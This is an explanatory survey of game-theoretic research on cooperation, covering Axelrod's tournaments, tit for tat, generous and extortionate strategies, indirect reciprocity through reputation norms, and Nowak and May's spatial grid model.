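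Tit for tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program and won with an average of 504 points, ahead of 500 for the runner-up. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) give the full score table in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that are never the first to defect, although two of them made an exception for the last two rounds. These eight scored about 600 against one another.

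The ranking of the eight nice programs depended mostly on two lower-placed programs, Downing's and Graaskamp's, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit for tat scored 597 against each, while the other seven nice programs averaged 277 against Downing's and 343 against Graaskamp's. Axelrod argued that tit for tat did well because it avoids needless conflict, retaliates at once, forgives at once, and is simple enough for an opponent to work out that cooperating with it scores better.

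Rapoport and colleagues kept the tournament's scores but changed its format, dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and having the group winners play a final. Tit for tat won 11% of these contests and the original runner-up won 30%. When they ranked programs by the number of opponents beaten, as most sports do, tit for tat came last. This ranking matters little for evolution, which depends on total payoff. The group results are more serious, because tit for tat's original victory depended heavily on two particular opponents.

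Axelrod published his analysis and held a second tournament with 63 programs, this time without telling entrants how long the games would last. Each pair played five games, averaging 151 rounds, and tit for tat won again. He also ran a version in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank with its score, much as in the replicator equation. Programs that scored well by exploiting weak opponents declined once those opponents had disappeared, and a handful of nice strategies dominated.

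### Mistakes

The programs in these tournaments never defected by accident. If one of two tit-for-tat players does, its partner retaliates in the next round, while the first player copies the partner's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, and each earns an average of 1 per round instead of 2. Another accident may restore mutual cooperation, but it is just as likely to produce mutual defection. In a long game the pair cooperates in only half of all moves, however rare the accidents are, because accidents lead out of mutual cooperation as readily as into it. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) reviews later tournament analyses that also identify such errors as a particular weakness of tit for tat.

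To compare possible remedies, theorists use four probabilities to describe a strategy that remembers only the previous round. Each is the probability of cooperating after one of that round's four possible outcomes. The probabilities below for the generous strategy are for b = 3 and c = 1.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
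| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Generous tit for tat always returns cooperation and, with probability q, forgives a defection by cooperating. In a long game, a constant defector earns qb per round against it, while a cooperator earns b − c, so defecting brings no advantage if q is at most 1 − c/b, or two thirds in the example. At w = 0.9 the limit is 63%, and it falls to zero at w = c/b, where only strict tit for tat keeps defectors out. At q = 2/3, an accidental defection provokes a retaliation one time in three, a retaliation against that one time in nine, and so on, for an average of half a further defection.

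In simulations that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1992, a small fraction of tit-for-tat players was essential for cooperation to start in a varied population, but more generous players then replaced them. In 1993 Nowak and Sigmund proposed win-stay, lose-shift as a better strategy than tit for tat. It repeats its last move after earning one of the two higher payoffs and changes it after earning one of the two lower ones. If two players use this strategy and one defects by accident, the defector earns a high payoff and defects again, while the partner earns a low payoff and switches to defection. Both then earn a low payoff, so they return to cooperation after only two disrupted rounds.

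This also makes the strategy vulnerable. A deliberate defector gets b in the first of the two rounds and nothing in the second, while a cooperator would have earned 2(b − c), so defection is unprofitable in a long game only if b is greater than 2c. If another round is not certain, w must also exceed c/(b − c), which is one half in the example, compared with one third for tit for tat. Win-stay, lose-shift maintains cooperation well but is bad at starting it, because against a constant defector it cooperates in every other round and loses an average of 0.5 per round.

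Win-stay, lose-shift does have one advantage over both forms of tit for tat. If it defects by accident against someone who always cooperates, it earns 3 and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators cannot spread through its population by random drift.

### Why no strategy is safe

Unconditional cooperators are a danger to tit for tat because, without mistakes, both strategies always cooperate with each other and earn the same. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum used ties of this kind in 1987 to prove that no pure strategy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game if w is high enough. Their counterexample to tit for tat involves two mutants at once. Suspicious tit for tat defects in the first round and copies thereafter, so it and tit for tat take turns defecting. Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it keeps cooperating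 after the first defection, and the suspicious player then cooperates too. It otherwise earns the same as tit for tat, so it can spread.

García and van Veelen extend the argument to a chain of invasions. In a population of tit-for-tat players at w = 0.9, unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. Once they make up more than about 63% of the population, a constant defector earns more than the 20 that residents earn, and defection takes over.

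A population of defectors can also return to cooperation. Suspicious tit for tat always defects in such a population, so it too can become more common by chance. When its share exceeds about 10%, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent's previous move can invade, because its early cooperation leads the suspicious players to cooperate from then on. García and van Veelen show that every equilibrium of a sufficiently long repeated game, cooperative or not, can be upset in this way.

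Their simulations support this. Strategies of unlimited complexity evolved in populations of 512 and 1,024, with w = 0.75, and average payoffs rose and fell as cooperation spread and collapsed. In their view, greater cognitive ability would not end these cycles, and the amount of cooperation over time depends more on which mutants tend to appear.

But the proof depends on exact ties in payoff, and mistakes break many of them. For example, an accidental defection reveals whether the partner is playing tit-for-tat or cooperating unconditionally. Boyd showed in 1989 that a strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players make mistakes. The theorem rules out a strategy that stays dominant forever in an idealised game, but real populations might stay cooperative for a very long time.

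### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. Decades of research on the game had missed this. Press and Dyson called such strategies zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant in their proof that equals zero.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a simpler proof. The player chooses the four probabilities so that the expected change in the player's own chance of cooperating, from one round to the next, always equals

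α × own payoff + β × partner's payoff + γ,

where α, β and γ are fixed numbers. A probability cannot rise or fall for ever, so over a long game these changes average to zero. The same combination of the two average payoffs must then be zero too, and the partner has no way of altering that.

An extortioner uses this to claim a fixed multiple of the partner's gain. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player can secure twice the partner's payoff by cooperating with probability 5/7 after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a share y of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 5y/7 of them. The extortioner then earns 3y − 5y/7 = 16y/7 per round, and the partner earns 3 × 5y/7 − y = 8y/7. The partner does best by always cooperating, and then earns 8/7 (about 1.14) per round. The extortioner earns 16/7 (about 2.29), which is more than the 2 that each would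 earn from mutual cooperation.

The same mathematics allows a player to take the larger share of a loss. Suppose a player always returns cooperation and forgives 2 defections in 11. Both players earn 2 if the partner always cooperates. For any shortfall, this generous player loses 1.5 times as much as the partner does. (Generous tit for tat is an extreme case, which guarantees the partner a payoff of 2 whatever the partner does and bears the whole loss itself.)

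### Why generosity spreads

The extortioner and the generous player from these examples earn the following per round in a long game.

| Payoff to | against a generous player | against an extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| Generous player | 2 | 0.5 |
| Extortioner | 1 | 0 |

When an extortioner meets a generous player, the extortioner earns twice as much. But against either kind of partner, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would. Two extortioners earn nothing because each waits for the other to cooperate. In a population of one extortioner and one generous player, the extortioner earns more. In any population of four or more, generous players earn more on average, regardless of how many of the players are generous.

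Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved a more general version. They identified the zero-determinant strategies that, under weak selection, no mutant can replace with a higher probability than a neutral mutant would have. In a population of N, these are the cooperative strategies for which the partner's loss is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) times the player's own. For large N this ratio approaches one half. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who forgives at random must therefore forgive fewer than 2 in 7 defections. This excludes generous tit for tat, which forgives two thirds of them. Tit for tat is also excluded, because it never forgives.

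Stewart and Plotkin also simulated 1,000 populations that each began with 100 extortioners, using the same b and c. These populations evolved towards generosity. When mutants could adopt any strategy with a memory of one round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict. Win-stay, lose-shift also did well, although they found one strategy that can displace it. Which strategy does best depends on the population size, the mutation rate and the strategies available.

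Extortioners still help cooperation to start. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, populations of only constant defectors and win-stay, lose-shift players often remained stuck in defection. Extortioners earn the same as defectors when the two meet, so they can become common by chance, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace them. In simulations with all one-round strategies, selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten.

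Extortion can last if the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living in it, because extortioners then never meet each other. The extortioners must also adapt more slowly than their partners. The partners then soon switch to cooperation, their best reply, while the extortioners are slow to switch to open defection, which would now give them an even higher payoff. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, slowly evolving hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus.

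Experiments with human players have given mixed results. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), people played against programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. The programs enforced the predicted linear relation between the players' payoffs. People cooperated as often with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones, and their cooperation increased over time. The extortionate programs earned more, and half of them exceeded the payoff of mutual cooperation. In an earlier experiment by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, people punished extortion by refusing to cooperate fully, and the generous programs earned more. Extortion's success against individual people is still compatible with the evolutionary result, because these programs never played against copies of themselves.

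### Running the tournaments again

Many of these strategies were unknown when Axelrod ran his tournaments, and researchers have since tested how far his results depended on the entries he received. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code of all 63 programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original, won 31%, so Axelrod's single tournament could easily have had another winner. Borufsen's program resembles tit for tat but can break out of alternating or mutual defection. Every 25 rounds, it also checks whether its opponent seems to be random or mostly hostile.

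Knight and colleagues then added up to four newer strategies at a time, in nearly 79 million combinations. Tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments, depending on how many strategies joined. It had an advantage because cooperation in the field averaged 75% and many entrants had designed their programs with tit for tat in mind. When each move had a 1% chance of going wrong, cooperation fell to 65% and tit for tat lost its lead, finishing behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth.

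Generous strategies did well in a cooperative field. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from an earlier tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first, Borufsen's program second, generous tit for tat third and tit for tat fourth. Other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

In a larger tournament with 272 strategies, most of the top places went to strategies that computers had trained by trial and error. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) had developed such strategies against more than 170 opponents in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. These strategies cooperate with one another and exploit weaker programs, contrary to Axelrod's advice not to be too clever. The best of the 1980 entries was Borufsen's program, in 16th place. The 1980 entries placed higher when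 players sometimes made mistakes. One came fifth at an error rate of 1%, and one came third at 5%.

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performs well across diverse settings. Tournaments keep low-scoring strategies in play, so a strategy can continue to score well against opponents that evolution would have removed.

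In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) took this into account by calculating fixation probabilities for every pair among 164 strategies. The best invaders were strategies trained to maximise their total payoff. The strategies that best resisted invasion had evolved a handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which copies of the same strategy recognise each other.

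## Reputation: helping those who have helped others

Tit for tat works only if the same two players are likely to meet again. In a large town most pairs of people meet once or never, but strangers still help one another. Third parties may return the help, as when A helps B, C hears of it, and C later helps A. The biologist Richard Alexander called this indirect reciprocity and saw it as the basis of moral systems.

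### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave every player a public score. It starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps someone and falls by one when the player refuses. A strategy is a number k, and a player helps anyone whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to +5, so k = −5 means helping everybody and k = +6 means helping nobody.

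In one simulation, 100 players started with random strategies and met in 125 pairs per generation. Each player had 2.5 meetings on average and almost never met the same partner twice. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, after 166 generations every player had the strategy k = 0, which is to help newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

A simpler version shows how much people must know about each other. Let a player's image be good or bad according to that player's last decision as a donor. Discriminators refuse a recipient whose image they know to be bad and help everyone else, and they know any given player's image with probability q. Among discriminators, a defector gets b only from donors who don't know its image, so it earns b(1 − q) for each turn as a recipient. A discriminator pays c for each turn as a donor and receives b for each turn as a recipient, or b −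 c over the two. Discriminators do better if b − c is greater than b(1 − q), which simplifies to

q > c/b.

This rule has the same form as the one for direct reciprocity, w > c/b, but q, the chance of knowing someone's reputation, replaces w, the chance of meeting again. In the running example, q must exceed one third.

The rule assumes a long game. In a short one, a defector benefits from starting with a good image, so the average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In each round, every player has one meeting and is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient. With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators need more than two rounds on average if they know everyone's image and more than five if they know half of the images.

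Reputations are harder to know in large groups. In another simulation, about ten random observers saw each meeting and nobody else learned of it. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, but only 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

### The cost of refusing

Image scoring gives discriminators no reason to discriminate. A donor's decision sets their image until their next turn as a donor, and in between they are a recipient once on average. If a share x of the population are discriminators, the chance that their next donor is a discriminator who knows their image is qx. Helping therefore lowers a player's payoff by c and raises it by bqx on average, whatever the recipient's image.

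This sum does not depend on the recipient's image, so if helping a good recipient benefits the donor, helping a bad one benefits the donor just as much. Suppose that q is one half and 90% of players are discriminators. A discriminator who refuses to help a defector saves 1 but loses 1.35 in later help, so a player who helps everybody does better. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein raised this objection in 2001.

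In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations with mutation, unconditional cooperators became more common among discriminators by chance, defectors then exploited them, and discriminators eventually replaced the defectors. Cooperation lasted much longer without unconditional cooperators.

Mistakes make matters worse. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, give a formula for the long-run share of players with a good reputation when observers sometimes misjudge. In a population of discriminators under image scoring, that share is one half, however rare the errors. Anyone who refuses to help a player with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, so a single error spreads, much as an accidental defection does between two tit-for-tat players. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd concluded in *A tale of two defectors* (2003)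 that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once players make errors.

### Judging by the recipient's reputation

Observers can avoid this problem by distinguishing refusals to help good players from refusals to help bad ones. Robert Sugden had proposed such a rule, called standing, in 1986. It is one of many social norms, each of which combines a rule for judging donors with a rule for acting as one. If the judgement can depend on the donor's action and both players' earlier reputations, there are 256 possible judging rules. Combined with 16 possible rules for acting, they make 4,096 norms.

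In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched through the possible combinations of strategies and rules for assigning reputations, and found eight that sustain nearly full cooperation and that no rare mutant can invade. Under all eight, players help recipients with good reputations, which earns the helper a good reputation even if it was bad before. Refusing to help such a recipient earns a bad reputation. Players with good reputations refuse to help those with bad ones, and keep their good reputations when they do.

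The eight norms differ only in how they judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. Each can count as good or bad, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Two norms ignore the donor's earlier reputation, and the table compares them with image scoring.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
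|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

Under stern judging, a good reputation is worth b, because a player is a recipient once on average before the next judgement and only good recipients get help. Suppose observers misjudge 5% of actions and everyone learns the same judgement. Helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good reputation from 5% to 95%. In the running example this is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, more than the cost of 1. Refusing a bad recipient brings the same 2.7 and also saves the cost. The formula puts 95% of the population in good standing, compared with half under image scoring.

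In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated the evolution of norms among 64 tribes of 64 people, each tribe with its own norm. Within a tribe, people copied successful strategies. When two tribes came into conflict, the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's. The tribes converged on stern judging under every method of deciding conflicts that they tested. Pacheco and colleagues attribute this to the norm's clarity, since under it every encounter offers exactly one good move and one bad move. But their result depends on public reputations and on competition between groups.

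Glynatsi and colleagues have since worked out which norms are stable at any error rate, including norms that assign reputations partly by chance or allow costly punishment. They also found norms under which every strategy earns the same payoff, a counterpart of the zero-determinant strategies in repeated games. For example, suppose observers always approve of help and also approve of two thirds of refusals. With b = 3 and c = 1, a refusal saves 1 but has a one-in-three chance of losing a reputation worth 3, so helping and refusing give the same expected payoff. With the same b and c, generous tit for tat can also forgive at most two thirds of defections.

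In all these models, players inherit or copy a way of acting. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) instead fixes only the rule for judging. Each player learns from its own payoffs whether to help, based on its own reputation and the other player's, which it sees with probability q.

### When people judge for themselves

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that one observer judges each action and tells everyone, so if the observer is wrong, the whole population is wrong in the same way. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, gave each player a private list of who is good and who is bad. Players saw 90% of the interactions between others and misperceived 5% of what they saw.

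Under stern judging, a single mistake can spread. Suppose one observer wrongly marks a player as bad. When someone later helps that player, the mistaken observer marks the helper as bad, while everyone else marks the helper as good. If the mistaken observer refuses to help the player, everyone else marks the observer as bad. Such disagreements multiply until reputations are random, and stern judges can no longer tell defectors from cooperators.

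Hilbe and colleagues then let each norm compete with unconditional cooperators and defectors in a population of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1. The table shows how much of the time each strategy prevailed.

| Norm | Followers of the norm | Unconditional cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89% | 0.3% | 11% |
| Standing | 30% | 4% | 66% |
| Staying | 24% | 6% | 70% |
| Judging | 50% | 0% | 50% |
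| Stern judging, simple standing and two others | under 1% each | 0.1% or less | over 99% |

Followers of "judging" come to regard everyone as bad, so they behave exactly like defectors. Under the four norms in the bottom row, a bad player who refuses to help another bad player becomes good, so defectors can gain good reputations by refusing one another. In a population with equal numbers of norm followers, cooperators and defectors, the followers regarded between 31% and 50% of defectors as good.

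Consistent standing differs from stern judging only in letting a bad donor regain a good reputation by helping a bad recipient. This makes it easier to recover from a disagreement, but recovery can still take a long time, and new errors occur meanwhile. Even if players see every interaction, they cooperate in fewer than 70% of decisions once the error rate exceeds 5%. Some mutants that differ from consistent standing in a single judgement can also invade.

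*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) replaces good and bad with a continuous scale. It traces the differences in recovery speed mainly to how each norm judges a good donor who helps a bad recipient. Stern judging condemns that donor. In this model, seeing only some of the interactions slows recovery but doesn't change which norms are stable, so errors seem to be a greater threat than incomplete observation.

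Local information can be just as damaging. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a prisoner's dilemma on random networks in which players judged partners by their behaviour towards others. Stern judging always died out. Tit for tat, when it was available, took over in almost every run if players remembered their partners' last moves perfectly.

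Theorists have proposed three main remedies. The simplest is gossip, which makes private reputations more nearly public. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms which fail under private judgement could still sustain full cooperation if people shared and discussed what they had seen. They cite an experiment in which gossip changed beliefs even among people who had witnessed the same events.

A second remedy is generosity, which lets tit for tat recover from mistakes. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. Occasionally judging a bad act as good adds confusion and lets defectors in. Occasionally helping a player one considers bad is useful in a few cases but doesn't restore full cooperation.

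Graded reputations are more promising. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), players keep a numerical score for every other player and help anyone whose score is above a threshold. One misperceived action rarely moves a well-regarded player below the threshold, so most errors correct themselves. This approach brings back the scores of 1998 and combines them with judgements that take the recipient into account.

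### What people do

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, tested the image-scoring model on 79 participants. They played in groups, and each had six chances to give money to another member. The donor didn't know who the recipient was but saw how often that person had given or refused before. Players knew they would never meet the same person with the roles reversed, which ruled out direct reciprocity. Recipients who got money had significantly better records, relative to their group's average at that point, than those whom donors refused.

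Nine later studies with similar designs found the same result. In a closer replication with 60 players, recipients who got money had scores averaging 0.92 above their group's mean, and those who got nothing averaged 0.46 below it. A second analysis of the same data found the effect only after excluding players who always gave or always refused.

These results show that people respond to a record of giving, but not whether they excuse justified refusals. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, designed an experiment to separate image scoring from standing. Glynatsi and colleagues still describe the evidence on this point as mixed.

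Outside the laboratory, reputations form over years of shared history. Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, studied 496 people in four rural Colombian communities. Each participant saw photographs of the adults in their community and marked those who were especially generous or selfish. In one game, participants divided 20,000 to 30,000 pesos (about 5 to 8 dollars) between themselves and anyone in the photographs. In a second, they could take a coin placed on each photograph, and in a third they could pay 1,000 pesos to destroy 4,000 of someone else's. Nobody learned who had given, taken or punished.

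People gave mostly to those whom they themselves considered generous, and giving within pairs tended to be mutual. Reputation in the wider community still mattered after controlling for these personal ties. The correlation between being widely considered generous and receiving money ranged from 0.50 to 0.66 across the four communities. People with selfish reputations attracted more punishment in three of the communities, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.84, but punishment in the fourth was too rare to tell. People with selfish reputations were more likely to lose coins in the taking game in only one community.

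The data are correlational, so they cannot show whether a good reputation causes others to help. Redhead and colleagues also suspect that need complicates the link between reputation and help, because the poorest people may seem selfish when they have little to give, and some neighbours help them anyway. In two of the communities, people whom many neighbours called generous were often called selfish by many others.

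## Cooperators on a square grid: Nowak and May's model

Direct reciprocity and reputation both require players to remember something about one another, which many organisms cannot do. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put players with no memory on a square grid and let them play only with their neighbours. Cooperators survived, and the model became the standard example of network reciprocity, the support cooperation gets when individuals interact only with their network neighbours.

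May sets out the rules in *Necessity and Chance*. Each cell of the grid holds one player, who either always cooperates or always defects. In every round, a player plays against the eight surrounding cells and its own. Playing against oneself makes sense if a cell stands for a group that holds a territory. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets the temptation T from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. The highest scorer among a cell's owner and its eight neighbours then takes over the cell. All cells update at once, and nothing after the starting arrangement depends on chance.

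With T above 1, this is almost a prisoner's dilemma. But a cooperator facing a defector gets 0, the same as a defector would, so the game lies exactly on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. May reports that giving mutual defection a small positive payoff, which makes the game a true prisoner's dilemma, does not change the findings qualitatively.

### Payoffs at an edge

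Only meetings with cooperators pay anything, so a player's score depends on how many cooperators it meets.

| Player | Cooperators met, own cell included | Score | Score at T = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator deep inside a cooperating block | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cooperator on a straight edge of the block | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Defector facing that straight edge | 3 | 3T | 5.7 |
| Defector at the corner of a defecting block | 5 | 5T | 9.5 |

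Along a straight edge, each defector and the defectors beside it score 3T, while the cooperators it touches score 6. The defector becomes a cooperator if 6 is greater than 3T, which means T must be below 2. The cooperators on the edge don't switch, because they also touch interior cooperators who score 9. Below that threshold, the whole edge therefore moves one row into the defectors' territory each round.

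At a corner of the defectors' territory, defectors can have the advantage instead. The corner defector scores 5T, and the cooperators next to it copy it if 5T exceeds the 9 scored by the cooperators behind them, which happens when T is above 1.8.

Below 1.8, large clusters of defectors shrink, and above 2, clusters of cooperators stop growing. Between these values, both kinds of cluster can grow, cooperators along straight edges and defectors from corners. The pattern never settles, and the share of cooperators fluctuates around 31.8% from almost any starting arrangement.

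The 31.8% comes from a special case, a single defector in a field of cooperators. The defector scores 8T, more than any cooperator's 9, so all its neighbours copy it. After t rounds the pattern is 2t + 1 cells wide. It is a square whenever t is a power of 2, and in between, its corners grow outwards while its sides erode. Averaging the share of cooperators inside the pattern from one square to the next gives roughly 12 ln 2 − 8, or 0.318. May admits that he and Nowak did not know why the same number also fits the irregular patterns.

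### One cell at a time

The model became famous for its symmetrical patterns, which look like Persian carpets. The patterns also raised the suspicion that the results came from the way computers update a grid. Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), objected that social systems seldom have a global clock. People and animals act at different times, so each faces a slightly different situation from the one who acted before.

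They repeated the simulation on a 99 × 99 grid with a single defector in the centre. When all cells changed together, they reproduced Nowak and May's pattern. When at most one cell changed at a time, still copying the highest scorer nearby, every cell was defecting within about a hundred generations. They found the same outcome from any starting arrangement with at least one defector.

The scores at the edge show why. Suppose T is between 1.8 and 2, and one defector on a straight edge becomes a cooperator before its neighbours change. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators instead of three, so they score at least 7.2. No cooperator next to them scores more than 7, so they stay defectors, and the new cooperator copies them at its next turn. When all cells change together, the whole row switches at once, which avoids this problem. Defectors still spread from their corners,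 because 5T exceeds 9. If T is below 1.75, a defector touching four cooperators scores less than 7, and the new cooperator's neighbours can become cooperators too.

Huberman and Glance also let players act on out-of-date scores. More cooperation survived as the delay grew, but the results still differed from those with a global clock.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with simulations that dropped all the artificial features. They scattered the cells irregularly, let lower scorers sometimes win a cell by chance, and updated cells continuously. According to May, cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of temptation values, but the Persian carpet patterns could no longer arise. He also pointed out that some real populations change in step, and Huberman and Glance had conceded that seasons can synchronise reproduction.

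Later simulations mostly support the reply. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, found that the order of updating rarely matters. The main exception under Nowak and May's copying rule was a group of snowdrift games with T above 5/3 and S below about 0.3, which includes Huberman and Glance's game. Huberman and Glance's result was correct, but they had tested only one value of T, from the small region where the order of updating matters. Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, studied cases between synchronous and asynchronous updating and reported evidence of a first-order phase transition, in which the outcome changes suddenly rather than gradually.

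### The snowdrift game on a grid

Cooperators do better in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma when everyone meets everyone, so one might expect a grid to help them there too. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli tested this in 2004 with a less rigid copying rule, in which a neighbour takes over a cell with a probability proportional to its payoff advantage. In a large mixed population, this rule leads to the replicator equation.

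Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, expresses the cost as a single number, r = c/(2b − c), so the share of cooperators in a mixed population is 1 − r. Doebeli and Hauert report that the share on a grid is higher than this only when r is very small. At moderate r it is lower, and at high r cooperators die out, although a mixed population would keep some.

The shape of the clusters explains this. In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, two cooperators get 2 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets 1 while the defector gets 3. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 8 from its eight neighbours, while each neighbour earns 3. A lone defector among cooperators earns 24, while each neighbour earns 15. A player who differs from all its neighbours earns more than they do, so solid blocks of either type break up. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, by contrast,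 a lone cooperator earns −8, and cooperators can survive only by staying together.

EvoLudo, Hauert's tutorial site, shows the difference by starting both games with a broad stripe of cooperators between defectors. In both, the cooperators first spread outwards, but the edge becomes ragged and lets defectors in. In the prisoner's dilemma, compact clusters then split off and move through the defectors' territory. In the snowdrift game, cooperators grow branches, and even single cooperators persist where a branch breaks off, but defectors hollow out the stripe until only a skeleton remains. Cooperators on thin branches have defectors on most sides, and each of these defectors profits from the contact.

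The timing of updates has the opposite effect in a version of the game where each player cooperates with some probability instead of always or never. When all cells update together, players on the grid cooperate about 10% of the time under conditions where a mixed population would reach 30%, according to EvoLudo. When cells update one at a time, the grid raises cooperation.

In *Cooperate with thy neighbour*, a commentary published with the 2004 paper, Taylor and Day (2004) noted that the clusters change from round to finger-like where cost equals benefit, which is where the snowdrift game becomes the prisoner's dilemma. They called the transition perplexing. It is even stranger because the payoffs change smoothly at that point, and Nowak and May had found their compact clusters right next to it.

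This pattern also conflicted with earlier work by Timothy Killingback and Doebeli, who reported in 1996 that a grid increases cooperation in the hawk-dove game, which has the same order of payoffs as the snowdrift game. In 2005 Sysi-Aho and colleagues let players choose the best reply to their neighbours instead of copying them. The grid again raised cooperation at some values of T and lowered it at others, but the two ranges were swapped.

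### Comparing games, grids and rules

These studies differed in several ways at once, so nobody could tell which difference mattered. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, had already compared many games under three copying rules, with four or eight neighbours and with both orders of updating. He found that a grid supports cooperation in a small but important part of the prisoner's dilemma, and that the order of updating hardly matters. But he ran each simulation for only 48 rounds on a 51 × 51 grid, which left strategies little time to spread across it, so that the grid's size would not affect the result. Roca and colleagues objected that populations of this size need well over 1,000 rounds to settle when copying involves chance.

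Their own simulations ran for 10,000 rounds with 10,000 players. They set the reward to 1 and the punishment to 0 and varied the other two payoffs in small steps, which gave 1,681 games covering the three dilemmas and the game without a dilemma. They repeated each game 100 times for every combination of network and rule. The rules included Nowak and May's "copy the best" and several that involve chance. The networks were grids where each player had four, six or eight neighbours, and random networks in which everyone had the same number of neighbours as on the grid. They used the random networks to separate the effect of having few partners from that of living side by side.

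| Game | Rules with chance | Copy the best |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | almost no effect | much more cooperation |
| Snowdrift game | less cooperation | more cooperation |
| Stag hunt | more cooperation | more cooperation |

The table shows the effect of grids with six or eight neighbours, compared with a mixed population. It explains the contradictory findings on the snowdrift game, since Killingback and Doebeli used "copy the best" while Hauert and Doebeli used a rule that involves chance. When Roca and colleagues kept the rule fixed, the results changed smoothly across the border between the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma.

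The finding about the prisoner's dilemma is more awkward for the theory, because this is the game that made Nowak and May's model famous. Doebeli and Hauert considered it beyond doubt that spatial structure promotes cooperation in that game. But they also say that cooperators persist only over a rather small range of costs, so the two claims are closer than they sound. Roca and colleagues averaged over all prisoner's dilemmas, and a small range has little effect on such an average. A grid can still help cooperators survive under rules that involve chance, but only if the cost of cooperating is low.

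Even "copy the best" supports cooperation only up to a limit. If players don't meet their own cell, a cooperator on a straight edge scores 5 + 3S and the defector opposite scores 3T, so cooperators advance if T − S is below 5/3. This threshold matches the main boundary between cooperation and defection that Roca and colleagues found with eight neighbours. In the donation game, b must be more than four times c, so the running example, where b = 3 and c = 1, does not meet the condition.

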